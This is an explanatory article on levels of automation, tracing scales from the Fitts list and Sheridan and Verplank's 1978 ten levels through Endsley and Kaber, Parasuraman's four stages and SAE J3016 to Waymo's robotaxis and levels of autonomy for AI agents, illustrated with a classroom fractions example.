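# Levels of Automation, from Sheridan and Verplank's Scale to Personalised Learning

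## What is a level of automation?

A level of automation is a step on a ranked scale of how much of a decision or task a machine handles and what remains for a person. Engineers first wrote such scales for machines that people operate from a distance. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying undersea robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drew up one with ten levels, and others have since written scales for cars and spacecraft. In 2021 Inge Molenaar, an education researcher, proposed six levels for personalised learning.

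When a pupil has just added two fractions with different denominators, choosing the next problem is a small decision of the kind these scales describe. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this happens in classrooms with learning software. Some programs let students choose what to practise, others assign the task that best fits an estimate of what the student still needs to practise, and sometimes the teacher steps in and assigns something else. These approaches can also be combined. The software might offer three problems and let the pupil pick one, or the teacher might set the week's topic and leave the individual problems to the software. The pupil might ask for something harder without saying what. All of these arrangements could lead to the same fractions problem, but they differ in who decides what.

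*Balancing Teacher and Student Agency* (2026), a study of software that helps teachers pair pupils up, concludes from earlier research that neither full learner control nor full instructor control suits every case. *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026) gives some reasons. Students may feel frustrated when a system with full control steps in against their expectations. If students have full control instead, they may feel overwhelmed, or may loosen the limits on help until they get something close to the answer.

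Describing the mixtures requires three terms, the first of which is automation. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) takes its definition from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, for whom automation means that a machine carries out a function that a person used to carry out. By this definition, a dishwasher automates washing-up because people used to do it by hand, and a program that picks fractions problems automates something that teachers and textbook authors used to do.

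Function allocation means deciding which parts of a task go to the person and which to the machine. In the fractions problem, the parts include marking the last answer, estimating what the pupil understands, picking the next problem and putting it on the screen. Function allocation is an old idea, but it is still in use. For example, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) draws on it to divide research work between scientists and AI systems.

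A level of automation describes how people and software divide control over a particular decision or task. It does not describe a whole classroom, because a program that picks every problem may have no control over who sits together. Nagashima and colleagues, following earlier work by Vincoli and others, separate four areas in which students and software may divide control: what content to study, when to get help, what data to share, and whether to work with others, and with whom.

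### The Fitts list

The older approach to function allocation assigned each function entirely to either a person or a machine. Its best-known guide is a list of eleven comparisons between the two in a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951). Ten psychologists wrote the report under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, who edited it, and engineers call the comparisons the Fitts list.

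| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
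| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of the entries were based on measurements. In one experiment the psychologists cited, pilots sat blindfolded and disoriented in an aircraft, then had to level it once they could see their instruments. They took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls, and an automatic pilot would have responded much faster. The psychologists admitted that other entries were closer to informed opinion, and added that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. Some entries are now out of date. No machine could reason inductively in 1951, but machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning.

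Read literally, the list implies a rule that each function should go to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. The machine would mark a fractions answer, and the teacher would work out why a pupil has lost heart. Choosing the next problem is harder to assign because it requires both fast calculation over past answers and judgement. Under the rule, the whole choice must go to one side, which rules out software that proposes three problems and lets the teacher pick one.

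A finer list of functions would answer this objection when the functions can be separated. Proposing and picking, for example, can be listed as two functions, each with its own owner. But sometimes they cannot be separated. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, imagined a person and a computer who both find relevant precedents for a decision, after which the computer suggests a course of action that agrees with the person's intuition. It is hard to say which of them made that decision, and a finer list would not help. Licklider also observed that the designers of some large computer systems of the time had aimed at full automation and fallen short, so the operators mainly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate.

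The 1951 report did sketch partial automation, a few pages before the list. Henneman and colleagues described four possible traffic-control systems: a fully automatic one, an automatic one that people monitor, a semi-automatic one in which people perform the critical functions, and one in which people do most of the critical work with the help of better displays and data. They meant the four only to illustrate the range. They doubted the second, because people who watch a machine for long periods grow bored and inattentive, and suggested that machines should monitor people instead. But a designer cannot use the list's eleven comparisons to tell the third system from the fourth. In 1962, Fitts himself called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

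In the textbook *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015) present automation as a continuum from fully manual performance to full automation. They trace the first set of levels to Sheridan and Verplank's work on supervisory control.

### Supervisory control, sharing and trading

In the late 1970s, human divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that worked on the seabed alone. Remote-controlled vehicles were clumsy, especially when the water was murky or signals were delayed. Sheridan and Verplank proposed adding a modest amount of computing to the vehicle and keeping people for the planning and higher-level decisions. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a computer runs the task for short periods. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine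 systems*, compares the person to a supervisor with a human subordinate. The supervisor states goals and limits, typically as rules of the form "if this pattern, then that action", and the machine carries out the task with its own sensors and motors.

A thesis project by T. L. Brooks at MIT shows the arrangement at work. To have a mechanical arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator guides the arm to the nut, presses a button to record the position, and enters a short string of commands. The arm then grips the nut, gives it half a turn and pulls. If it meets more than a set force, the nut is still on the bolt, so the arm moves back, lets go and repeats the turn. If it meets less, the nut is free and the operator has control again. At any point the operator can stop the arm with a button or take over by pulling on the control stick.

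Sheridan and Verplank distinguished two ways of working with such a machine. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times, with one handing it over to the other. Brooks's operator trades control, because the arm works on the nut alone until it finishes or the operator interrupts.

De Winter and colleagues use cars to explain the difference between sharing and trading control. The driver and the car share the steering when the wheel applies a gentle turning force towards the middle of the lane while the driver's hands stay on it. They trade control of the speed when adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, takes over until the driver takes it back. A driver can use both systems at once, sharing one part of the driving and trading another. A warning light counts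 as neither, since the driver still has to decide and act alone.

The meaning of "supervisory control" varies. *Toward AI standardization* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, treats it as the same thing as traded control. Sheridan and Verplank used the term more broadly, so that a supervisor could order the machine either to share a task or to take it over. "Shared control" now applies to decisions as well as physical tasks. When a pupil picks the difficulty and the software picks the problem, they share control in this sense because each settles part of the same decision, even though they choose one after the other.

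In a conference paper on undersea robots, Sheridan and Verplank gave the computer four possible roles, two for each way of working. A computer that shares control may relieve the person by making the work easier, or extend the person by raising performance above what they could normally reach. With the fractions problem, software relieves a teacher by removing the exercises a pupil has already done. It extends the teacher if it finds an error that recurs across months of answers from the whole class, which few teachers would have time to look for.

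When a person trades control to a computer, the computer may back the person up, taking over only if the person fails, or replace the person altogether. Toyota's Guardian system, which *Toward AI standardization* describes, is a backup. The driver steers while the system watches the surroundings and overrides the driver when danger is immediate. A classroom backup might set a problem only if the teacher had not set one within a minute. Software that sets every problem replaces the teacher in that decision, though not in the rest of the lesson.

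### Ranks without distances

Sharing and trading are kinds of arrangement, and neither is inherently more automated than the other. A scale of levels adds an order. The scale is ordinal, so its steps are ranked but the distances between them mean nothing. In a race, for example, the runner in second place may finish a tenth of a second behind the winner and a minute ahead of the third. Similarly, level 4 is higher than level 2 but not twice as automated, and the step from 2 to 3 may matter far more in a classroom than the step from 3 to 4.

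Only the order of the levels carries information, which limits the arithmetic that anyone can do with them. Suppose that one program works at level 1 when it picks problems and at level 4 when it gives hints, while another works at level 2 for both. The averages are 2.5 and 2, so the first program looks more automated. But relabelling levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 5, 6 and 7 would keep the same order. The averages would then be 4 and 5, and the second program would look more automated even though neither program had changed.

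Levels of automation cannot always be ranked. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a formal study of systems that combine people, software and machinery, defines each level by the set of actions available to the automation. If one program may do everything another may do and more, its level is higher. But if one may pick problems but not give hints, and the other may give hints but not pick problems, neither set contains the other, and a designer who ranks them has to decide which action counts for more.

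### The human in the loop

A human is in the loop when a person takes part in each decision, by making the choice, approving it or being able to stop it in time. The loop is the cycle of observing, acting and observing the result. People use "in the loop" loosely, and it can cover very different roles. A teacher may choose a fractions problem from a list the software supplies, approve a single problem it proposes, or have a veto over a problem that otherwise goes to the pupil. Or she may only see a notice of what the software has already sent.

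Approval and veto differ when the teacher is too busy to respond. If the software needs her approval, the pupil waits, but if she has only a veto, the software sends the problem to the pupil. A veto also helps only if she has time to use it. In a class of thirty where each pupil finishes a problem every minute, the software makes a choice every two seconds, and no teacher can check choices at that rate. A teacher who is only informed of a decision has even less control, because she can change what the pupil does next but had no part in the decision itself. Engineers call it an out-of-the-loop problem when a person who has only watched a machine is slower and worse at noticing its failure and taking over.

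A single level can put the same person in more than one of these positions. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) has a level called full automation, at which software on the ground makes and carries out mission plans and reports the results to operators, who check on it at regular intervals. One level lower, the software needs people to approve its mission plans, but it may act on its plans for handling faults without approval. An operator at that level is therefore in the loop for mission planning but out of it for fault handling.

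## What do the ten levels of 1978 say?

The ten levels fill a three-page table in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical report from MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory. Sheridan and Verplank reviewed what engineers then knew about working underwater from a distance. A teleoperator is a machine with its own sensors and motors that a person controls from somewhere else. The report's 188 pages cover the vehicles, the jobs they did, their controls and programming languages, and how well people could work with a mechanical arm.

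Anyone who needed a job done on the seabed in the 1970s could send a diver, a crewed submersible or a remote-controlled vehicle. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and the longer they worked at depth, the longer they needed to decompress. A crewed submersible needed a pressure hull and life support, so it cost much more than the same vehicle without a crew. Remote vehicles were improving quickly. Television cameras already worked in less light than the human eye needs, and sonar could form images in water too cloudy for cameras or eyes. But divers were still better at handling objects, sensing by touch and working out what to do.

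A fixed machine could do the undersea jobs that never varied, but many jobs were different each time and needed a robot that nobody could yet build. Breakdowns at sea were also expensive, which made engineers cautious. Meanwhile, computers were getting smaller and cheaper. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) explain in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that levels of automation offered some of the benefits of an autonomous machine without the need to build one. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

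### One arm, two decisions

T. L. Brooks's mechanical arm ran on a system called SUPERMAN and could take a nut off a bolt. The program for this task is short enough to show exactly what the operator decided and what the computer decided.

The program has fourteen lines. The first shifts all the recorded positions to match the arm's starting position, so that the same program works for any nut. Most of the others are movements, grips and labels that mark places in the program. Only one line contains a test, which checks whether the nut is still on the bolt.

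A second program puts the nut in a box. Its positions are fixed because the box is always in the same place. The operator can join the two programs and store them under one button. Pressing it removes the nut, drops it in the box, brings the arm back to where the operator left it and returns control to the operator.

The arm's level of automation depends on which decision is being rated. The operator decided that the nut should come off, worked out how, and pressed the button. For that decision, the arm is at the bottom of the 1978 scale, where a person does everything up to handing over to the computer. But the computer also makes a much smaller decision repeatedly, which is whether to give the nut another turn. It does so without asking anybody, which puts the arm somewhere near level 7 for that decision.

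Both answers are right because they are about different decisions. The original title of the table limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues complain that researchers have since stretched the levels to cover everything a team of people and machines does. They also point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Brooks's arm, for example, is fully autonomous at deciding whether a nut is still on its bolt.

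### Two wordings

Many people know the levels from a shorter list in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), a paper about which functions to automate and how far. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) takes its list from the 1978 report instead. The table below compares the two versions, with some of the longer entries shortened.

| Level | 1978 report | 2000 list |
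|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human does the whole job, then turns it over to the computer to implement | Computer offers no assistance; human takes all decisions and actions |
| 2 | Computer helps by determining the options | Computer offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Computer helps to determine options and suggests one, which human need not follow | Computer narrows the selection down to a few |
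| 4 | Computer selects an action, and human may or may not do it | Computer suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Computer selects an action and implements it if human approves | Computer executes its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Computer selects an action, informs human in plenty of time to stop it | Computer allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution |
| 7 | Computer does the whole job and informs human what it did | Computer executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human |
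| 8 | As level 7, but informs human only if human explicitly asks | Computer informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Computer does the whole job and decides what the human should be told | Computer informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the human | Computer decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human |

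In the middle and towards the top the two versions mostly agree, but levels 1, 3, 6 and 10 changed in ways that matter.

In the 1978 wording of level 1, a computer carries out what the person has decided. The 2000 wording defines level 1 as work with no help from a computer. Under that wording, Brooks's nut program no longer fits level 1, and it doesn't obviously fit level 2 either, because the computer doesn't offer the operator any options.

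At level 3 of the 1978 list, the computer recommends one of the options, while in the later list it cuts them to a few without recommending any. A teacher who sees forty fractions problems with one starred can still pick any of the others, but if the computer shows only three, the teacher can't pick a fourth and may not know that it exists. Johnson and colleagues raise this as a problem for the order of the levels. Getting the options seems a lesser role than selecting one, but if the computer can filter them and the person has no other way to find out what they are, it is not clear who holds the power.

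The later version of level 3 is a common design. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) used the 2000 list to sort data-exploration software that uses charts and lets both the person and the program take the initiative. In 20 of the 36 papers, the program offered the user a few options. The review found only five of the ten levels in use. At the highest of these, the program acts by itself and then informs the person.

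At level 6, the 1978 phrase "plenty of time" later became "a restricted time". The 1978 wording requires the designer to warn the person early enough to act. The newer wording allows any time limit, however short, so a program that gave a teacher half a second to object would still count as level 6.

A program's level can depend on what happens when a time limit runs out. One program in the review helps people sort documents into topics by proposing to merge or split groups, and it gives the user some time to accept or decline. This sounds like level 5, because the program makes the change when the user clicks "accept". A similar program that also made the change when time ran out would be at level 6, though its screen might look exactly the same.

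The two versions differ most at level 10. The 1978 list adds only one power at this level, which is deciding whether the job should be done at all. The computer can still tell the person afterwards if it judges that the person should know. In the 2000 list, it decides everything and ignores the human. A smoke alarm system that judges for itself when to turn on the sprinklers and then rings the building's owner is at level 10 in the 1978 wording, but it hardly fits the 2000 wording because it informs the owner.

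### Level 6 in full

The original table described each level and, beside the description, listed what the human does in one column and what the computer does in another. Arrows between these two columns showed which step depended on which.

Johnson and colleagues reproduce level 6 in this form. They add two functions from level 8, a request from the human to be told what happened and the computer's reply, so that one diagram contains all the basic elements. Without those two, level 6 looks like this:

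| Human | Computer |
|---|---|
| Requests options | Gets options |
| Requests that the computer select an action | Selects an action |
| Approves the action | Starts the action |

The steps run from left to right and then down. Suppose a pupil has just added two fractions correctly. The teacher asks the software what could come next, and it collects the problems that would fit. She asks it to choose one, and it picks a subtraction problem and shows her. She approves, and the software sends the problem to the pupil.

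So far this could just as well be level 5. The description in the first column makes it level 6, because it requires the computer to inform her in time to stop the problem from going out. If she says nothing, it goes out. But Johnson and colleagues noticed that neither of the other columns includes a function for stopping. A programmer who built level 6 from the functions alone would give the teacher a button to approve the problem but no button to stop it.

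They attribute the omission to thinking of the work as a sequence. The teacher has to watch the computer while it works in order to stop it in time, and a list of successive steps has no place for continuous watching. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to the diagram than to the written description, which plainly assumes that somebody is watching.

Among the functions, only the human can request options and only the computer can tell. From this, Johnson and colleagues infer that the human always begins the activity and has an unstated duty to monitor it. That fits most of the scale, but not the 1978 description of level 10, where the computer decides whether to do the job.

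They use the same level to show how little a reader can learn about a machine's autonomy from the number 6. The computer can do every part of the task itself, so it is fully autonomous if autonomy means self-sufficiency, but it does nothing until the human asks, so it has no autonomy if the word means freedom from outside control. A reader who took six out of ten to mean "about half autonomous" would be wrong in both senses.

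### What the short list left out

The 2000 list has no column for the human. Johnson and colleagues object that it focuses only on the computer, whereas the original layout showed that both were involved.

This matters because the functions are of two kinds. Getting options, selecting one and starting it are work on the task itself, while requesting, approving and telling are how the person and the computer coordinate. Much of the second kind disappears along with the human column. At level 2 of the short list, for instance, the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, but the list doesn't specify whether anyone asked for them. A list of problems is level 2 whether it appears when a teacher presses a button or pops up while she is explaining something to the class. She would probably care more about that difference than about the one between levels 2 and 3.

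Two smaller omissions from the later version made the scale look more rigid than it was. The original table had a footnote about other possible variations, and its title limited it to a single decision. Without these, readers can easily mistake the ten levels for a complete set of the ways a person and a computer can work together, and apply them to whole machines. Sheridan, who co-wrote both versions, later remarked that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

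Some criticism of the 1978 scale is really about the short list. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reprints the list, calls it "mind-limiting", and describes computer autonomy as central to Sheridan and Verplank's levels. This is a natural reading of the list, which ends with a computer ignoring the human, but an odd description of the report, in which Sheridan and Verplank recommended modest help from computers and expected the need for people and computers to interact to "increase, not diminish". Shneiderman also objects that the scale has only one dimension, and this objection applies to both versions.

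### The next problem at ten levels

The table below applies the 1978 wording to the choice of a pupil's next problem. The human at each level is the teacher. The last column shows how each level differs from the one before.

| Level | How the next problem reaches the pupil | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The teacher thinks of a problem and types it in. The software displays it. | (Starting point) |
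| 2 | The software lists problems that would fit. The teacher picks one and sends it. | The software finds the options |
| 3 | The software lists the problems and recommends one. The teacher sends whichever she likes. | The software makes a recommendation |
| 4 | The software picks one problem. The teacher sends it, or doesn't. | The software selects |
| 5 | The software picks a problem and sends it once the teacher approves. | The software starts the action |
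| 6 | The software picks a problem, shows it to the teacher and sends it five minutes later unless she stops it. | Silence counts as consent |
| 7 | The software picks a problem, sends it and tells the teacher which one it was. | The software no longer needs consent |
| 8 | The software picks a problem and sends it. The teacher finds out which one if she asks. | The teacher has to ask |
| 9 | The software picks a problem and sends it. It tells the teacher only when its rules count the choice as worth reporting. | The software decides about telling |
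| 10 | The software decides whether the pupil needs another problem. If so, it proceeds as at level 9. | The software decides whether to act |

The last column shows that the scale combines at least four questions: who finds the options, who selects one, whose consent the computer needs, and who hears about it afterwards. The software finds the options from level 2 onwards and takes over selection across levels 3 and 4. At level 5 the teacher must press a button to approve the action, at level 6 she may press one to stop it, and at level 7 she has no button. Levels 8 and 9 change only what she is told afterwards. The software also takes over two other tasks. It starts the action from level 5 onwards, and at level 10 it decides whether there is anything to do.

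Levels 7, 8 and 9 therefore involve the same amount of automation in one sense, because the software does the same work and the pupil gets the same problem at the same moment. The levels differ in how much the teacher knows. That may be very important, for example if the software has misjudged a pupil and keeps setting work that is too easy. But it is odd to call a program more automated because it sends fewer messages.

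Because the scale ties these questions together, it also leaves out some sensible arrangements. A teacher might choose ten problems on Sunday evening and let the software decide which of them each pupil gets. The human finds the options and the computer selects, which is the reverse of level 2. No level describes this, because the computer helps find the options at every level from 2 upwards. The scale also has no level for software that notices by itself that a pupil is ready for something new, picks a problem and waits for the teacher to approve it. Such software would take the initiative, as at level 10, but need the teacher's consent, as at level 5.

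A rough count suggests that ten levels can cover only a small part of the sensible ways to divide work between a teacher and software. Suppose that either the teacher or the software can find the options, select one, start the action and decide whether a problem is due. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 combinations. If the software may also need approval, allow a veto or need neither, and may report always, on request or when it chooses, the total is 16 × 3 × 3, or 144. Many of these combinations make no sense, such as asking a teacher to approve a problem she has just picked herself, but far more than ten remain.

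The scale also has room for only one human, while a classroom has at least two kinds, teachers and pupils. If the pupil takes the teacher's place in the table, the lower levels still work well, since the pupil can pick from a list, follow a recommendation or agree to a suggestion. The upper levels work poorly because the pupil always sees on the screen which problem the software has chosen. Levels 8 and 9 could therefore apply only to something less visible, such as the reason for the choice.

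## How did later scales change the idea?

The 1978 scale combines several questions in one number, including who finds the options and who selects one. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) separates these questions by dividing a task into four roles and giving each role to the person, the computer or both. The roles are monitoring (scanning displays to see the system's state), generating (coming up with options or strategies), selecting (deciding on one of them) and implementing (carrying it out).

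Kaber and Endsley wanted a scale that would suit pilots and air traffic controllers as well as people who run factories or remote-controlled machines. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), they explain that operators in all these jobs have several goals and several tasks to attend to at once, with little time.

The taxonomy has ten levels, from manual control to full automation. Two of them look like this:

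| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |

At both levels, a teacher would pick the pupil's next fractions problem and the software would put it on the screen. With decision support, she can add her own problem to the software's list, while a rigid system limits her to the problems already there. The 2000 wording of the ten levels doesn't capture this difference, because a program that narrows the selection to three problems is at level 3 whether or not the teacher can use a fourth.

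Four roles, each with three possible holders, make 81 combinations, and Endsley and Kaber named ten of them. The teacher who chooses ten problems and lets the software decide which pupil gets which still fits none of these levels, because she generates the options alone and the computer selects. The nearest is level 8, automated decision making, where the teacher and the computer would both generate options and the computer would select.

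The order of the levels also involves some judgement. From level 7 to level 8, the computer takes over selecting an option, but the person regains a part in generating the options. Level 8 ranks higher only if selecting counts for more than generating.

The four roles also leave out two functions from the 1978 table, approving and telling. The older scale places a teacher who must approve each problem far from one who only hears about it afterwards, but the newer scale has no column for this difference. Endsley and Kaber were more interested in which roles keep an operator alert. In their experiment, people's performance improved most when the computer helped to carry out actions, as long as it didn't fail.

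### Four stages, four levels

In the 2000 paper that made the short list of ten levels famous, Parasuraman and colleagues argued that one number was not enough to describe a whole system. They distinguished four stages of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a profile of four levels.

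These stages split Endsley and Kaber's monitoring role in two, because collecting readings is different from working out what they mean. They also combine the roles of generating and selecting options into one stage.

A hospital ward shows why the stages matter. Suppose that a patient's blood pressure falls after an operation.

| Stage | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A nurse measures the pressure every hour | A monitor measures it continuously and sounds an alert when it falls too low |
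| Analysing it | A doctor works out why it fell | Software gives a diagnosis |
| Selecting an action | The doctor chooses a drug and a dose | Software recommends a treatment, or settles on one itself |
| Carrying it out | A nurse injects the drug | An infusion pump delivers it at a set rate |

One hospital might buy the monitor and the pump but leave diagnosis and the choice of treatment to its doctors. Its profile is high, low, low, high. Another might buy the monitor and software that diagnoses and recommends a treatment, while its nurses still inject the drugs. Its profile is high, high, medium, low.

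Neither hospital is more automated at every stage, so ranking them requires deciding how much each stage matters. The 1978 scale, applied to the choice of treatment, would put the first hospital at level 1 and the second at about level 4. Those levels are correct for that decision but leave out the pump. The two hospitals also risk different accidents, since a faulty pump delivers the wrong dose, while a faulty diagnosis may lead to the wrong drug.

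The stages are less distinct than the table suggests. An alert, for example, involves some analysis, because it uses a limit that somebody chose to sort readings into those that need attention and those that don't. A designer who classifies the alert as acquiring information may overlook that choice.

Parasuraman and colleagues would have a designer choose a profile by looking first at its effects on human performance: mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next), complacency and loss of skill. Diagnostic software might save a tired doctor some work. But the doctor might also examine patients less carefully because the software is usually right, and after a few years might find it hard to work without it.

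The secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose the monitor takes 1,000 readings a day, of which five mean real trouble. It catches all five but also sounds about 20 false alerts, one for 2% of the other readings. Four out of five alerts are then false, even though the monitor is right about 98% of the time. The ward may accept this because a false alert means a short walk for a nurse, but it could not accept the same error rate from software that chose doses and set the pump without asking anybody.

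The short list of ten levels suits some functions better than others because it describes decisions, with alternatives, approvals and vetoes. It is hard to say what a veto would mean for a device that measures blood pressure. *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, an article on classifying automation in air traffic control, describes one solution. A project in SESAR, a European programme to modernise air traffic management, gave each of the four functions its own set of levels.

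### Levels that change during use

A system's profile can also change during use. In adaptable automation, the person changes the level. An aircraft's autopilot is adaptable because the pilot can give it more of the flying or take some back at any time. In adaptive automation, the system changes the level, usually leaving more to the person when there is little to do, which keeps them in practice, and taking over more when the workload is high.

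"Adaptive" means something else in education. Adaptive learning technology changes problems, feedback or the order of topics according to a student's answers, and it can do this at a fixed level of automation. For example, software that picks every problem for every pupil all year stays at the same level. With adaptive automation, the teacher would choose the problems while she was keeping up, and the software would take over once ten pupils were waiting.

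Both arrangements have drawbacks. Adaptable automation gives people one more thing to do, often when they are busiest, and they may not notice that they need help. Adaptive automation depends on a measure of how busy the person is. If the measure is wrong, the system may take over work that the person was managing well or hand work back while they are still struggling.

In a middle course, the computer proposes a change and the person accepts or declines it. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, compared this with a computer that imposed the change. Forty people who were new to the task did a simulated air traffic control job while monitoring a gauge. The computer used their performance on the gauge, a measure of spare attention, to decide when the automation should start and stop. Some participants had no automation. The others had help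 with one of the four stages, and did one trial with proposed changes and one with imposed changes.

During the automated periods, people controlled the traffic better when the computer had suggested the change than when it had imposed it. They also did better with help in acquiring information than with help in making decisions. Clamann had expected suggestions to be a nuisance when the automation handled analysis or decisions, because people would have to stop and answer them. He found no evidence of this, but with five groups averaging eight people each, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

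Changing a task's level of automation is itself a decision, so it has its own level of automation. On the 1978 scale, a computer that changes the level once the person agrees is at level 5, and one that changes it and then informs the person is at level 7. A teacher might be happy for software to pick problems at level 7 but want to approve any change to that level.

### Six levels of driving

The best-known scale of automation for cars is J3016, which SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, first published in 2014 and last revised in 2021. It has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and drivers change the level whenever they switch on adaptive cruise control. Molenaar later modelled her levels of personalised learning on this scale.

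| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system can't continue | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Does not apply |
| 1. Driver assistance | Person, while the car either steers or controls speed | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2. Partial automation | Car steers and controls speed | Person | Person | Limited |
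| 3. Conditional automation | Car | Car | Person, when the car requests it | Limited |
| 4. High automation | Car | Car | Car | Limited |
| 5. Full automation | Car | Car | Car | Wherever a person could drive |

The last column refers to the operational design domain, the conditions a system is built for, which may include certain roads, speeds, kinds of weather or times of day. At level 4, the car must bring itself to a safe stop, for example by pulling over, if it can't go on.

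At level 2 the person behind the wheel has to watch the road the whole time, while at level 3 they may look away as long as they can take over when the car requests it. The two levels can look the same to a passenger, because in both the car may steer, brake and accelerate for an hour while the driver appears to do nothing. The 1978 scale misses the distinction because it has no function for continuous watching.

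J3016 assigns levels to individual features rather than to whole cars, so the same car may have adaptive cruise control at level 1 and a traffic jam system at level 3. Ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed, does not count as driving automation. The level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, not on how well it does it. A prototype designed to drive and stop itself safely is at level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel in case it makes mistakes. Emergency braking is at level 0 because it acts only for a moment. The scale therefore barely reflects the backup role that Sheridan and Verplank described, in which a computer takes over only if the person fails, although that role may save many lives.

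### Driverless taxis at level 4

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in several American cities. Waymo, which runs the country's largest fleet, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026, in Fortune). Its cars are at level 4, which means they drive without anybody behind the wheel, but only in certain places.

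Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that, over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a difference of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the difference was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. The cars operated at Level 4 in all three cities, so a passenger can use the level to know who is driving but not to judge how safe the ride is.

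On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to corrections by Waymo. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides nationwide but kept its taxis running on city streets.

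The crash figures and the ban are compatible because a rate averaged over millions of miles can be very good even if the cars repeatedly mishandle one rare situation. In this situation, people were working on the road. A driver at level 2 who saw the cones would be expected to brake, but at level 4 the car has to recognise by itself that a stretch of road it normally uses is closed.

Waymo's cars stayed at level 4 after the ban, and only their operational design domain shrank. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A shuttle that drives itself up and down a single street is also at level 4, so a J3016 level means little without a description of where and when it applies.

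### Levels for AI agents

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement.

The example used to explain the levels keeps the AI model, its tools and the task the same throughout. In it, a user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

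| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. | Take over any part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise. | Pause the agent and request changes |
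| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report alone. | Read the log or switch the agent off |

Only the level changes in this example, which supports Feng and colleagues' main argument that autonomy is a design decision. A capable agent can have low autonomy if it has to consult the user before every step, and a weak one can run unattended if its task is simple. J3016 likewise rates what a feature is designed to do. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

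They think low levels can be useful even when the agent could do more. A language learner, for example, gains more from practising than from having an agent translate everything, so a level 2 agent might deliberately leave some of the work to the learner. At level 4, they worry that users may approve requests without reading them.

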